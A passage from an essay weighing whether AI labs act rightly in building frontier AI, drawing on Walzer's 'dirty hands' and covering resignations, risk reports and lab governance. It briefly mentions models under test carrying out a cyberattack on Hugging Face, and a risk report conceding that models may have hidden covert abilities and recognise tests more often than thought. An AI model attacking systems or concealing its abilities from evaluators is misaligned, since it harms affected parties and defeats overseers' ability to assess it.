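It is also hard to say where complicity stops. The defender noted that LessWrong may have hastened the development of AI by drawing attention to its dangers. The opponent replied that "don't build a doomsday machine" is a simple and natural rule, while nobody thinks there is a rule against running a discussion forum. That answer deals with the extremes but not with the cases in between, such as a safety researcher at a lab or a company that rents computers to it. Because complicity comes in degrees, the idea is more useful for choosing between jobs than for judging everyone who works at a lab alike.

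### Distrust of one's own reasoning

Someone might accept every step of the case for building and still refuse because they don't trust themselves to judge it. People should be suspicious of an argument when its conclusion would make them rich and important. In September 2026, Nolan reported that Anthropic's sale of shares could value the company at close to $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a "fear-greed complex" that paralyzed him at Anthropic three years earlier. He says it has since spread across the San Francisco Bay Area, where people are "hardly thinking at all." This is one man's impression, but he is not hostile to Anthropic.

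The opponent in the LessWrong exchange thought that moral rules exist largely because people are bad at predicting the consequences of breaking them. The opponent's example was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed after misusing its customers' deposits. He might regret particular deals or political maneuvers, but the clearest point at which to stop was before touching the deposits. The opponent thought that if AI ended in disaster, the decision to race to build unaligned systems would look like an equally clear point at which to have stopped. The defender had told would-be builders to allow for their own bias, but they would have to decide how much to allow using the same judgment that is in doubt.

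Self-distrust has limits too. An argument can be sound even if the person making it stands to profit. People can also refuse for bad reasons, such as winning admiration or escaping hard decisions, although these rewards are small compared with a fortune in shares. And someone who completely distrusts her own reasoning can't use it to conclude that staying out is safer, since that also leaves people at risk. The sensible response is to let someone with less to gain make the judgment, or to set a limit before the money arrives. People should be most suspicious of claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as a founder's belief that her company will be more careful than the next one.

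### Researchers who resigned

Jacob Coxon worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026. In a thread on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.

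At OpenAI, Coxon wrote, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." He thinks people at Anthropic understand the stakes, but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build the technology themselves. This is the older chemist's argument. Coxon doesn't say that joining the race is always wrong, but he calls it a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack," and thinks that trying to solve alignment at speed should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available." He believes there may be better ones. In his view, a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face by models under test has made it more feasible for American labs to agree to slow down. Preventing a global race may take more drastic measures, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

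Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation." His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere and that money did not lead him to exaggerate, but it is much weaker evidence that he is right about better options being available.

Two of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he wrote, and both still worked at Anthropic. Nolan reports that Hubinger said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior," and that more senior employees were more worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less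 responsible competitors. Coxon and these two colleagues roughly agree on how dangerous the technology is, so their different choices must rest mainly on something else, such as what each thinks he can achieve from inside the company.

Another Anthropic resignation, in February 2026, was closer to George's refusal. Mrinank Sharma left because he could not reconcile his work with his values. *The world is in peril* (Müller 2026) calls him the company's head of AI safety. Nolan writes that several researchers have publicly quit AI labs over the past few years with warnings of catastrophe, and that they mostly criticized OpenAI. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the atomic bomb project during the Second World War, is an older precedent.

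Employees can object without resigning. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Coxon asked researchers whether they should quietly keep working because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions," and people who stay can call for those conditions.

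Troubled employees who stay also keep their scruples inside the company. Walzer hoped the candidate who made the ward boss's deal would be one who hated it, and a lab whose most troubled employees leave will have fewer such people when it next faces a hard decision. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei is already concerned that new hires at Anthropic do not come for its mission. But this reason for staying only works if the troubled employees can influence decisions and would still leave at some point, because otherwise a lab can keep their labor and ignore their objections.

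### What Soares asks of those who build

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is among the most pessimistic writers on AI. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his forum name, So8res (2026), he says he is unsure whether developers may rightly build something that could kill everyone because they expect to be more careful than their rivals, or whether being paid billions of dollars changes the answer. But he is confident that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence also takes on "an even greater responsibility to do everything in your power to *change the circumstances.*"

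On this view, George might be allowed to take the job, but he would have to spend his free time trying to get the laboratory closed. Builders can't easily dismiss this demand, because it follows from their own excuse. Someone who says that only the race justifies building has every reason to want the race to end. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) criticizes the company for warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

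But "everything in your power" is a very high standard. Read literally, it could require a lab to spend all its money and political influence on stopping the race, even if it lost the position that gave it that influence. Under a more workable version, a lab would have to tell the public what its leaders privately fear and lobby for rules that would let every company slow down. By that standard, Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down counts in his favor, and Anthropic's draft bill counts against the company insofar as it would have made dangerous models harder to block.

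Soares thinks Anthropic falls short on candor as well. By his account, Amodei changed the subject when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei insisted that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic, and Coxon denied this almost immediately. One evasive answer is weak evidence about a company's overall conduct. But voters are unlikely to demand different circumstances if the people building the technology will not tell them plainly how dangerous they think it is.

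## Justified but still wrong: the duty to admit it and pay

A lab could be right to build powerful AI and still wrong the people it puts in danger. Someone who holds this view can accept the lab's argument about consequences and also agree with its critics that nobody gave the lab permission. The lab would then owe amends, and to take that obligation seriously, it would need to know what it owed, to whom, and who could enforce the obligation.

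### Three kinds of guilty leader

Walzer ends his 1973 essay with three pictures of a leader who has done wrong for a good cause, and he thinks each is partly right.

Niccolò Machiavelli taught that a good man who wants to found or reform a republic must learn "how not to be good." Romulus murders his brother, and Numa lies to the people. "When the act accuses, the result excuses," Machiavelli wrote, and readers often take him to mean that good results make cruelty right. Walzer disagrees, because if good results made cruelty right, a ruler would not need to learn how not to be good. On his reading, the cruelty stays bad, but people decide it was worth it or, more likely, forget it while they praise the success. A prince wins power and glory if he succeeds and nothing if he does bad things badly, however good his intentions. Machiavelli names no penalty for the crimes themselves, leaving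 only prudence to restrain the prince, and never describes what the prince should think of himself.

Weber's tragic hero knowingly takes up violence to do good, gives up his soul, and suffers for the choice ever after. Walzer wants politicians to have a similar inner life, but he distrusts private suffering as a penalty. A leader who sends men to their deaths with a heavy heart tells us that we can't know how much his duty makes him suffer, and he is right, because he alone decides that. People suspect such a man of masochism or hypocrisy, and they are not always wrong. Walzer also thinks that other people should sometimes limit the suffering, since we don't want rulers who have lost their souls.

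The heroes of Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins* are Russian terrorists who kill, are ready to die for it, and wash their hands clean on the scaffold. Walzer finds this extreme but sees a sensible doctrine in it, which he compares to civil disobedience. A person breaks a rule because he believes he should, then accepts punishment or does penance. In Walzer's words, he has committed "a determinate crime" and owes "a determinate penalty." Once he has undergone it, his hands are as clean as human hands can be.

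Walzer prefers Camus's account because imagining a fitting punishment requires looking closely at the crime. The prospect of a penalty also makes leaders more hesitant to break the rules. The rest of us have reason to want that hesitation, because leaders act under uncertainty and commit crimes that they only think are necessary. Walzer thinks the limit should be what the rest of us can bear, rather than what the leader can bear, as it is for Weber's hero.

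The state punishes people who break its laws for moral reasons, but when a leader breaks a moral rule for reasons of state, Walzer can find no authority to set a penalty "short of the priest and the confessional." The early church did have such an authority. Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop, suggested that soldiers who had killed in war should stay away from communion for three years. Without such an authority, Walzer leaves it to citizens to punish the leader through argument and politics, though they may get their own hands dirty doing it.

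His scheme also fits a single order better than a continuing practice. The politician who orders torture commits one crime, whereas a lab that exposes people to danger does so again with each new model. Demetris Tillyris has argued that even in ordinary politics leaders dirty their hands constantly, so they must get used to it and can't expect to get them clean.

Walzer argues that a good outcome does not clear a leader of guilt for doing something awful. He is responding to a view he discusses in the work of the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that such a leader has committed a crime if his gamble fails but can drop his guilt if it succeeds. Walzer replies that the victims might absolve the leader when they see the happy result, but that "history has no powers of absolution." AI executives who may be tempted to wait for the outcome before admitting guilt face a further problem,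 because outcomes have many causes. If AI turns out well, it will be hard to tell whether any one lab's compromises were the reason.

### The case that nobody owes anything

Kai Nielsen would reject all of this. He held that someone who chooses the lesser evil may feel guilty without being guilty. He was not a utilitarian and called himself a "weak consequentialist," but he reached much the same verdict as utilitarians do. If a careful lab really does lower the total risk, the people it endangers are safer than they would otherwise have been, and a well-informed friend of theirs would have told the lab to go ahead. Calling its choice wrong as well gives nobody guidance about what to do next time.

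Guilt is also a form of suffering, and Walzer himself allows that an innocent person who has done something hard but justified deserves help escaping it. Punishment would be worse, and Tamar Meisels argues that it is "simply wrong" to punish a leader for doing what we ourselves wanted. Neil Levy argues that people with dirty hands are not blameworthy, because they had no real chance to act morally. The labs can't rely much on Levy's argument, since their founders chose to enter the race.

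Holden Karnofsky takes a similar attitude toward Anthropic's pause pledge. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he complains that many people treat any loosening of the policy as "inherently dishonorable," and he wants them to ask only whether the changes are good on the merits. He also worries that people who fear blame become reluctant to admit mistakes. He expects Anthropic to find it easier to report its risks honestly now that doing so no longer triggers a drastic penalty. This is awkward for Walzer, who wants leaders both to confess and to be punished, because if Karnofsky is right, a lab that expects punishment will confess less.

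### What a justified act can leave behind

Bernard Williams thought that many people recognize the idea of an act that is best on the whole but still involves "doing something wrong." For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend stops to help at a car crash and never arrives. She did the right thing, yet she owes the friend an explanation, and perhaps his train fare. Robert Nozick suggested that a justified breach of a rule may leave a "duty to make reparations." Nielsen's distinction between feeling guilty and being guilty doesn't remove this duty, because the duty concerns what she does next.

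A consequentialist can reply that apologizing is right on her view too, because apologies keep promises credible. The two views disagree only when an apology would do some harm and no good. If a lab expects an admission to lose it customers without making anyone safer, it should stay silent by Nielsen's reasoning but still owes the admission by Walzer's.

Michael Stocker explains why adding up an action's benefits can overlook what is owed to the people it wrongs. He writes that dirty hands involve "betrayals and violations of people, principles or values," not merely harm. People who relied on Anthropic's pause pledge have a complaint of this kind. The public received no such promise, so its complaint has to rest on the lab exposing it to danger without permission.

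Since Walzer's essay, philosophers have also argued about what a person with dirty hands should feel. Williams distinguished a bystander's regret from remorse. He distinguished both from "agent-regret," which a blameless person feels at having caused great harm. Stephen de Wijze thinks none of these fits someone who did wrong with good reason. He proposes "tragic-remorse," which moves a person to justify herself to the people affected and repair what she can. Cristina Roadevin thinks those people should offer "no-fault forgiveness" instead of punishment, though Peter Digeser fears that leaders would find forgiveness too convenient.

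The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that feelings such as regret can show that someone did wrong, since a parent may regret taking away a child's privileges without having done anything immoral. That is a good reason to judge labs more by what they admit and give up than by how troubled their leaders sound.

### METR's duty of admission

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published when METR was called ARC Evals, proposed a rule of confession for the AI industry. It urged developers to commit to pausing if their models' dangerous abilities exceeded what their protections could handle. Because careful developers might stop while careless ones rushed ahead, it also suggested an escape clause for that case.

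To invoke the clause, the developer had to believe that the risks from other developers' scaling were unacceptably high, and it had to have exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It could then, "in some scenarios," keep scaling while it worked with governments on immediate limits for every developer, itself included. It had to tell its employees, board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It also had to make clear that its own systems were among those posing an immediate risk of catastrophe, and to be "accountable for the decision to proceed."

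Such an admission would have stopped a developer from waiting to see how things turned out. But METR left the public off the list of people to tell, although the public would bear most of the risk. It also didn't explain what being accountable would involve, including who would judge the developer and what the penalty would be. Walzer found the same gap in politics.

A leader who hides a wrong commits a second one, because he stops citizens from holding him to account. In Dennis Thompson's phrase, he has "doubly dirty hands." Some philosophers, such as Richard Bellamy, think leaders should hide their wrongs anyway. Bellamy argues that democratic politicians should wear "clean gloves," because citizens who see how far politics falls short of its ideals may give up on liberal democracy. A lab has a weaker excuse for hiding a wrong than a government does, because it would be protecting confidence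 in a company and withholding what regulators need to know to decide whether to stop it.

Karnofsky would now "tone down" the clause's language about unacceptable and immediate risk, because he expects developers to spend a long time in the grey zone. That is a fair objection to wording that requires certainty, but a developer in doubt can still make the smaller admission that it can no longer show its models are safe and is going ahead anyway. Karnofsky's prediction that nobody would be alarmed is a reason to doubt that the announcement would be an effective tactic, but it doesn't affect whether the developer owes one.

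### What labs admit now

Anthropic has largely replaced the pause pledge with a duty to report. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds relatively little to the danger from other developers' models. It must also explain whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

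Further rules cover the situation METR had in mind, in which Anthropic concludes that the industry is imposing a high level of risk but defends going ahead partly by arguing that its own share is small. Anthropic must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what good its work at the frontier does, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the reports. If the small-share argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them too.

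These rules go further than METR's clause in some respects. Anthropic publishes the reports, with redactions, whether or not it has decided that its work is unsafe, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted version. But Anthropic only has to describe what it tried, whereas METR wanted a developer to exhaust the alternatives. METR also wanted the developer to state outright that scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic can instead acknowledge a risk and argue that the benefits outweigh it, which justifies the risk without admitting any fault. A company could meet every requirement while believing, with Nielsen, that it had nothing to apologize for.

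The reports do contain uncomfortable admissions. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that it had failed to detect. If they did, it thought catastrophic harm was only "somewhat likely to be mitigated." It also conceded that its models might have stronger covert abilities, and recognize tests more often, than it believed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident" in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

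According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also raised one of its risk ratings above "very low" to reflect uncertainty, but added that its own arguments probably still supported the lower rating. This falls well short of saying that its scaling is no longer safe. The disclosure about contractors' chats is franker, but it concerns a lapse, and Anthropic has admitted lapses before. In October 2024 it acknowledged that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of others, and it judged the resulting risk minimal. A company can admit errors like these without questioning its decision to build.

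In his review of the August document, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to be skeptical of such reports at first, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. His praise depends on presuming that the company is not "silently omitting the worst of it." Anthropic tried to check for omissions by giving its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asking whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model's response took 24 minutes and began with a note about its own conflict of interest. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice, but cautions that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

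METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all express an intention to explore accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by boards or third parties. An intention to explore these mechanisms commits the companies to very little.

### How a lab could pay

Labs have developed disclosure further than any other way of making amends. They could also submit to outside judgment, give up profit, or compensate the people they endanger.

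Outside judgment exists in a limited form. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that argued there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic gave the reviewers non-public material, and they concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Giving a critic access and accepting an unfavorable public verdict is a real sacrifice for a company. Karnofsky points out that the company has "relatively little recourse" if a reviewer is unreasonable, which is also why such a review is worth having.

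Unlike Walzer's politician, Anthropic has a judge, but the verdict isn't binding and the judge can't impose a penalty. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the safety officer still decide whether the company's assessment is adequate. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers models able to automate AI research and omits information readers would need to evaluate it, or when the Trust asks for one.

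Labs have probably also given up some profit by holding back models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In August, Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. These decisions are better described as precautions than as penance, because the forgone revenue doesn't go to anyone the labs have endangered, and a lab can keep using a withheld model itself. One analyst told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first if it didn't also pause internally.

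Walzer suggested that people might hear fewer lies from politicians if they denied power and glory to the greatest liars. Investors have no reason to penalize a lab in this way for risking other people's lives. In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on November 19, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion.

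The good that labs' products do helps to show that building them was worth the risk. A defender might say it also repays the public, but it doesn't settle a debt to people who never agreed to take the risk in exchange, just as the crash victim's recovery doesn't refund the train fare of the friend who waited. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work" and describes such benefits, including help with an Ebola outbreak and the discovery of more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software.

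Ordinary compensation exists for smaller harms. Anthropic has committed to covering the electricity price increases tied to its data centers, along with the transmission lines and substations they need. This harm is measurable, and the company has promised to pay for it, much as Walzer would want. For larger harms, the courts come closest to his missing executioner. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control, and Anthropic (2026) argued in its June policy framework that complying with federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law.

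Lawsuits can compensate people only if someone survives to sue and the company can afford to pay. A lab that thinks its technology could kill everyone can't promise to compensate people afterward. It would have to pay while it was still imposing the risk, for instance into a public safety research fund that it did not control.

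## Whether a private company may make this choice for everyone

Even if a lab admitted its wrongs and accepted a penalty for them, it would still have decided alone to put everyone else at risk. Many critics think this is the main problem. Walzer's politician acts for citizens who chose him and can vote him out if they decide he went too far. Nobody elected the heads of AI labs, and most of the people they endanger have no say in removing them.

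### Thompson on democratic dirty hands

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson thought that writers on dirty hands paid too much attention to the lone leader and his conscience. In *Political Ethics and Public Office* (1987), he described what he called democratic dirty hands. An elected official acts in the citizens' name and with their consent, so when he does wrong for their benefit, they share the guilt. But they can fairly share it only if they can judge the act, which means knowing about it, arguing over whether it was necessary, and being able to remove the official if they decide it wasn't. If Walzer's politician hides his order to torture the rebel leader, he implicates citizens in an act they had no chance to refuse.

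Thompson accepted that democracies need some secrets. Citizens can debate a type of secret action beforehand, or judge a particular act once the reason for hiding it has passed. A lab may likewise have good reason to hide how its model could help someone build a weapon, but it could still announce in advance what kind of danger would make it stop, and open its records of the decision later.

A lab doesn't act in the public's name, so on Thompson's reasoning the guilt for the lab's actions falls on the people who run, staff and fund it, and not on the public. But the public also lacks the powers that come with sharing the guilt. Anthropic's risk reports give outsiders a good deal to judge, but readers who conclude that the company should stop can do little except cancel a subscription or write to a legislator.

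Elected leaders can't speak for everyone either. An American president answers to Americans, but an AI that escaped human control would endanger people in Kenya and Vietnam just as much. If building dangerous AI required permission from everybody at risk, no single government could grant it. Still, many of those at risk could vote out the officials who gave permission, and they have no such power over a company's founder.

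### Karpf and the MisAnthropic statement

Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing down proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier lab, that labs in democratic countries commit to common rules, and that the United States coordinate with China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls these "potentially good ideas" and believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. But he objects that Amodei wants the public to trust the AI industry to regulate itself, under proposals that all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise whenever they got in its way.

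Karpf concentrates on the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He asks who would pay the evaluators at a lab. If they earned as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money would come from people deeply invested in the company. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He expects the relationship to resemble the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority over it held by METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator.

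METR's unfavorable verdict on part of Anthropic's February risk report shows that an evaluator without legal power can still publicly criticize the company it evaluates. Karpf's stronger point is that such an evaluator couldn't stop the company, which the verdict doesn't address. He is less convincing when he describes the whole plan as self-regulation, because he also writes that Amodei wants the government to require Anthropic's testing practices across the industry. A law that suits the company proposing it may be bad, but the government would still enforce it. Karpf would rather start with existing powers, and cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could do much more to hold the industry liable for harm.

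Two months later the Center for AI Safety organized a broader attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI despite its own warnings that such systems could slip out of control and leave too much power in a few hands. They say the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. They call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good."

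The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and a former prime minister of Nepal. Several moral philosophers signed, including Jeff McMahan and Niko Kolodny. So did leaders of PauseAI, who want AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. A few signatories have commercial interests in AI. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI and now runs another AI company.

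*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the signatories disagree on almost everything but are all alarmed by "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good." This range of views makes the statement hard to dismiss as one faction's complaint, but it also limits what the signatories can ask for. They agree that Anthropic should not be trusted with this power, but people who want to halt AI and people who want to accelerate it are unlikely to agree on who should have it.

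Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes the company as saying it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about the risks. That is a reasonable reply to a charge of carelessness or concealment, but it doesn't address the question of authority, since a company could have the best safeguards and still have no right to decide for everyone else.

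### Lack of permission and love of money

Critics make two accusations that are easy to confuse. One is that nobody authorized the labs to take these risks. The other is that the labs never faced a moral dilemma, because the wish for profit explains everything they do. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, comes close to the second. After Anthropic loosened its RSP, she said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) suspected both companies of seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Karpf is somewhere between the two accusations. He thinks Amodei's fear is real but comes second to his commercial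 ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public."

The accusation that an AI company lacks the public's permission to risk people's lives and the accusation that its founder is greedy could each be true without the other. A greedy drug company may have a regulator's permission to sell its product, and a founder who gave away every dollar would still lack the public's permission to put people at risk. Critics who say Amodei lacks that permission therefore don't need to prove that he is greedy, and proof of his sincerity wouldn't answer them.

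The second charge matters because, if money alone explained the labs' compromises, their leaders would be like the candidate who buys votes to enrich himself, and the idea of dirty hands would not apply to them. The best evidence of their motives would come from decisions in which safety conflicted with revenue and few outsiders were watching, since a company that only wanted profit would pay for safety only when it was cheap or when customers and regulators would notice. Records made at the time could show whether executives seriously considered the less profitable option, and why they rejected it. If every revision of a safety policy made business easier, that would also suggest that profit was the motive.

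The public evidence is mixed. Amodei's list of costly decisions counts against the purely commercial explanation, though announcing a sacrifice also helps the reputation of a company that markets itself as careful. Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake in the company, which simple greed does not easily explain. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that a special share will let each founder keep a say in the controlling vote even after giving away 98 percent. The pledges therefore leave in place the founders' power, which is the MisAnthropic signatories' main objection.

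We could know all of the founders' motives and still not know whether they faced a real dilemma. A founder can want to be rich and also be right that a more reckless company would take her company's place. Soares signed the statement despite being unsure whether building AI is wrong.

### Governments that have not decided

A defender of the labs can reply that elected officials know what the companies are building and have chosen to let them. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes a White House framework meant to dissuade Congress from overseeing frontier AI and to override state regulation of it. Bills such as the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026 have repeatedly stalled in committee. If citizens could restrain the labs through their representatives and don't, then by Thompson's argument some of the responsibility may pass to them.

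But a stalled bill doesn't give labs permission to go ahead. Congress may fail to act because its members disagree, because they don't understand the danger, or because companies have lobbied them. A lab that helps to shape the outcome, as Anthropic tried to do with its draft bill, can't then treat it as an independent public decision. The reply works better against the claim that a careful lab should leave the field to its rivals because it lacks authority, since the rivals lack it too. The objection gives every lab a reason to support a public decision and accept it once it comes, but it doesn't settle which labs, if any, should go ahead in the meantime.

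Companies also endanger strangers every day without asking them. Airlines fly over towns, and chemical plants store poisons near houses. But in most such cases, the government has decided on the strangers' behalf which risks to allow. In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration to sell a new drug, and a license to run a nuclear reactor. This defense covers much of what an AI lab does, including most of its chatbots' ordinary errors. It doesn't cover the danger that led the founders to start their companies, because no regulator has decided how large a chance of human extinction a business may create.

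### Anthropic's trust

If governments won't supply public control, a lab can try to build a substitute. Anthropic began by choosing to be a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors therefore don't have to put profit first, but the public has little power to enforce the balance, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue if directors fail to strike it.

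Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, whose job is to balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders control the election of the other three through their special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the general vote. Anthropic warns in its filing that ordinary investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that shareholders vote on (quoted in Lichtenberg).

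In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees now elect their successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

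The trust has no direct way to stop a dangerous model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. To block a release, trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen, and the directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. Frazier had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on such a decision. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust does get advance notice of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. That gives it time to object through its directors.

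So far the trust has visibly used its power to appoint directors, including Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. But one of its four seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still vacant in early October. By loops's count, this left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei, who could break a tie. The trust therefore went about five months without the majority it was entitled to.

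Other people can also overrule the trust. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that shareholders could apparently do so on terms the company had not published. Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that the founders and employees, acting together, can now overrule the trust. In early October the trust agreement was still secret, so outsiders could not check what rules bound the trustees.

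The arrangement may well protect Anthropic's leaders from investors who would push them to take more risks. But leaders whom investors can't remove are not necessarily answerable to the public, and may be answerable to hardly anyone. By Thompson's standard, the trust is a weak substitute because the people at risk can neither choose nor dismiss the trustees.

### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI's nonprofit has stronger formal powers. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has owned 26 percent of the company and had the power to appoint and remove every director. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker reports that ordinarily an internal group assesses each model, and chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether it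 is safe enough to release.

Many of the same people sit on the foundation's board and the company's, so the foundation's directors are often supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, said of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board without a vote. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra over cyber risks, but it could have done so without anyone overruling its chief executive, so the delay is not evidence that the committee has used its power. Aprill adds that outsiders struggle to judge how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

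In November 2023, under the earlier structure, the nonprofit's board used its greatest power and fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that safety was part of the reason for the firing, whereas an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust. On either account, the directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last, because the company could not run without its staff and its investors' money.

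The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, whose paper Gioino describes, think such guardians tend to defeat themselves. Their other example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent directors tried to end sales in Israel and its controlled territories in 2021. Its owner, Unilever, overrode them and gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell there. Fried prefers Anthropic's trust because, under the terms he examined before the share sale, a large enough majority of investors could abolish it, and that possibility would discourage trustees from going too far. Two failures are weak evidence for a general rule, and Fried acknowledges that Anthropic's arrangement hasn't been tested. His remedy also suits investors better than the public, because trustees who back down whenever investors strongly object could not stop a dangerous model that was making a lot of money.

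OpenAI's arrangement does have one advantage over Anthropic's. The foundation's powers are written into an agreement with California's attorney general, an elected official, so the company can't quietly drop them. If the structure got in the way of a share sale, Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement, but it would have to ask. But the attorney general answers only to Californians and was overseeing a charity's assets, not deciding how much danger the world should accept. A lab that wanted to go further could give a public body the right to halt a release and agree that the public would be told each time that body used the right or declined to.

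## Whether staying out would change anything

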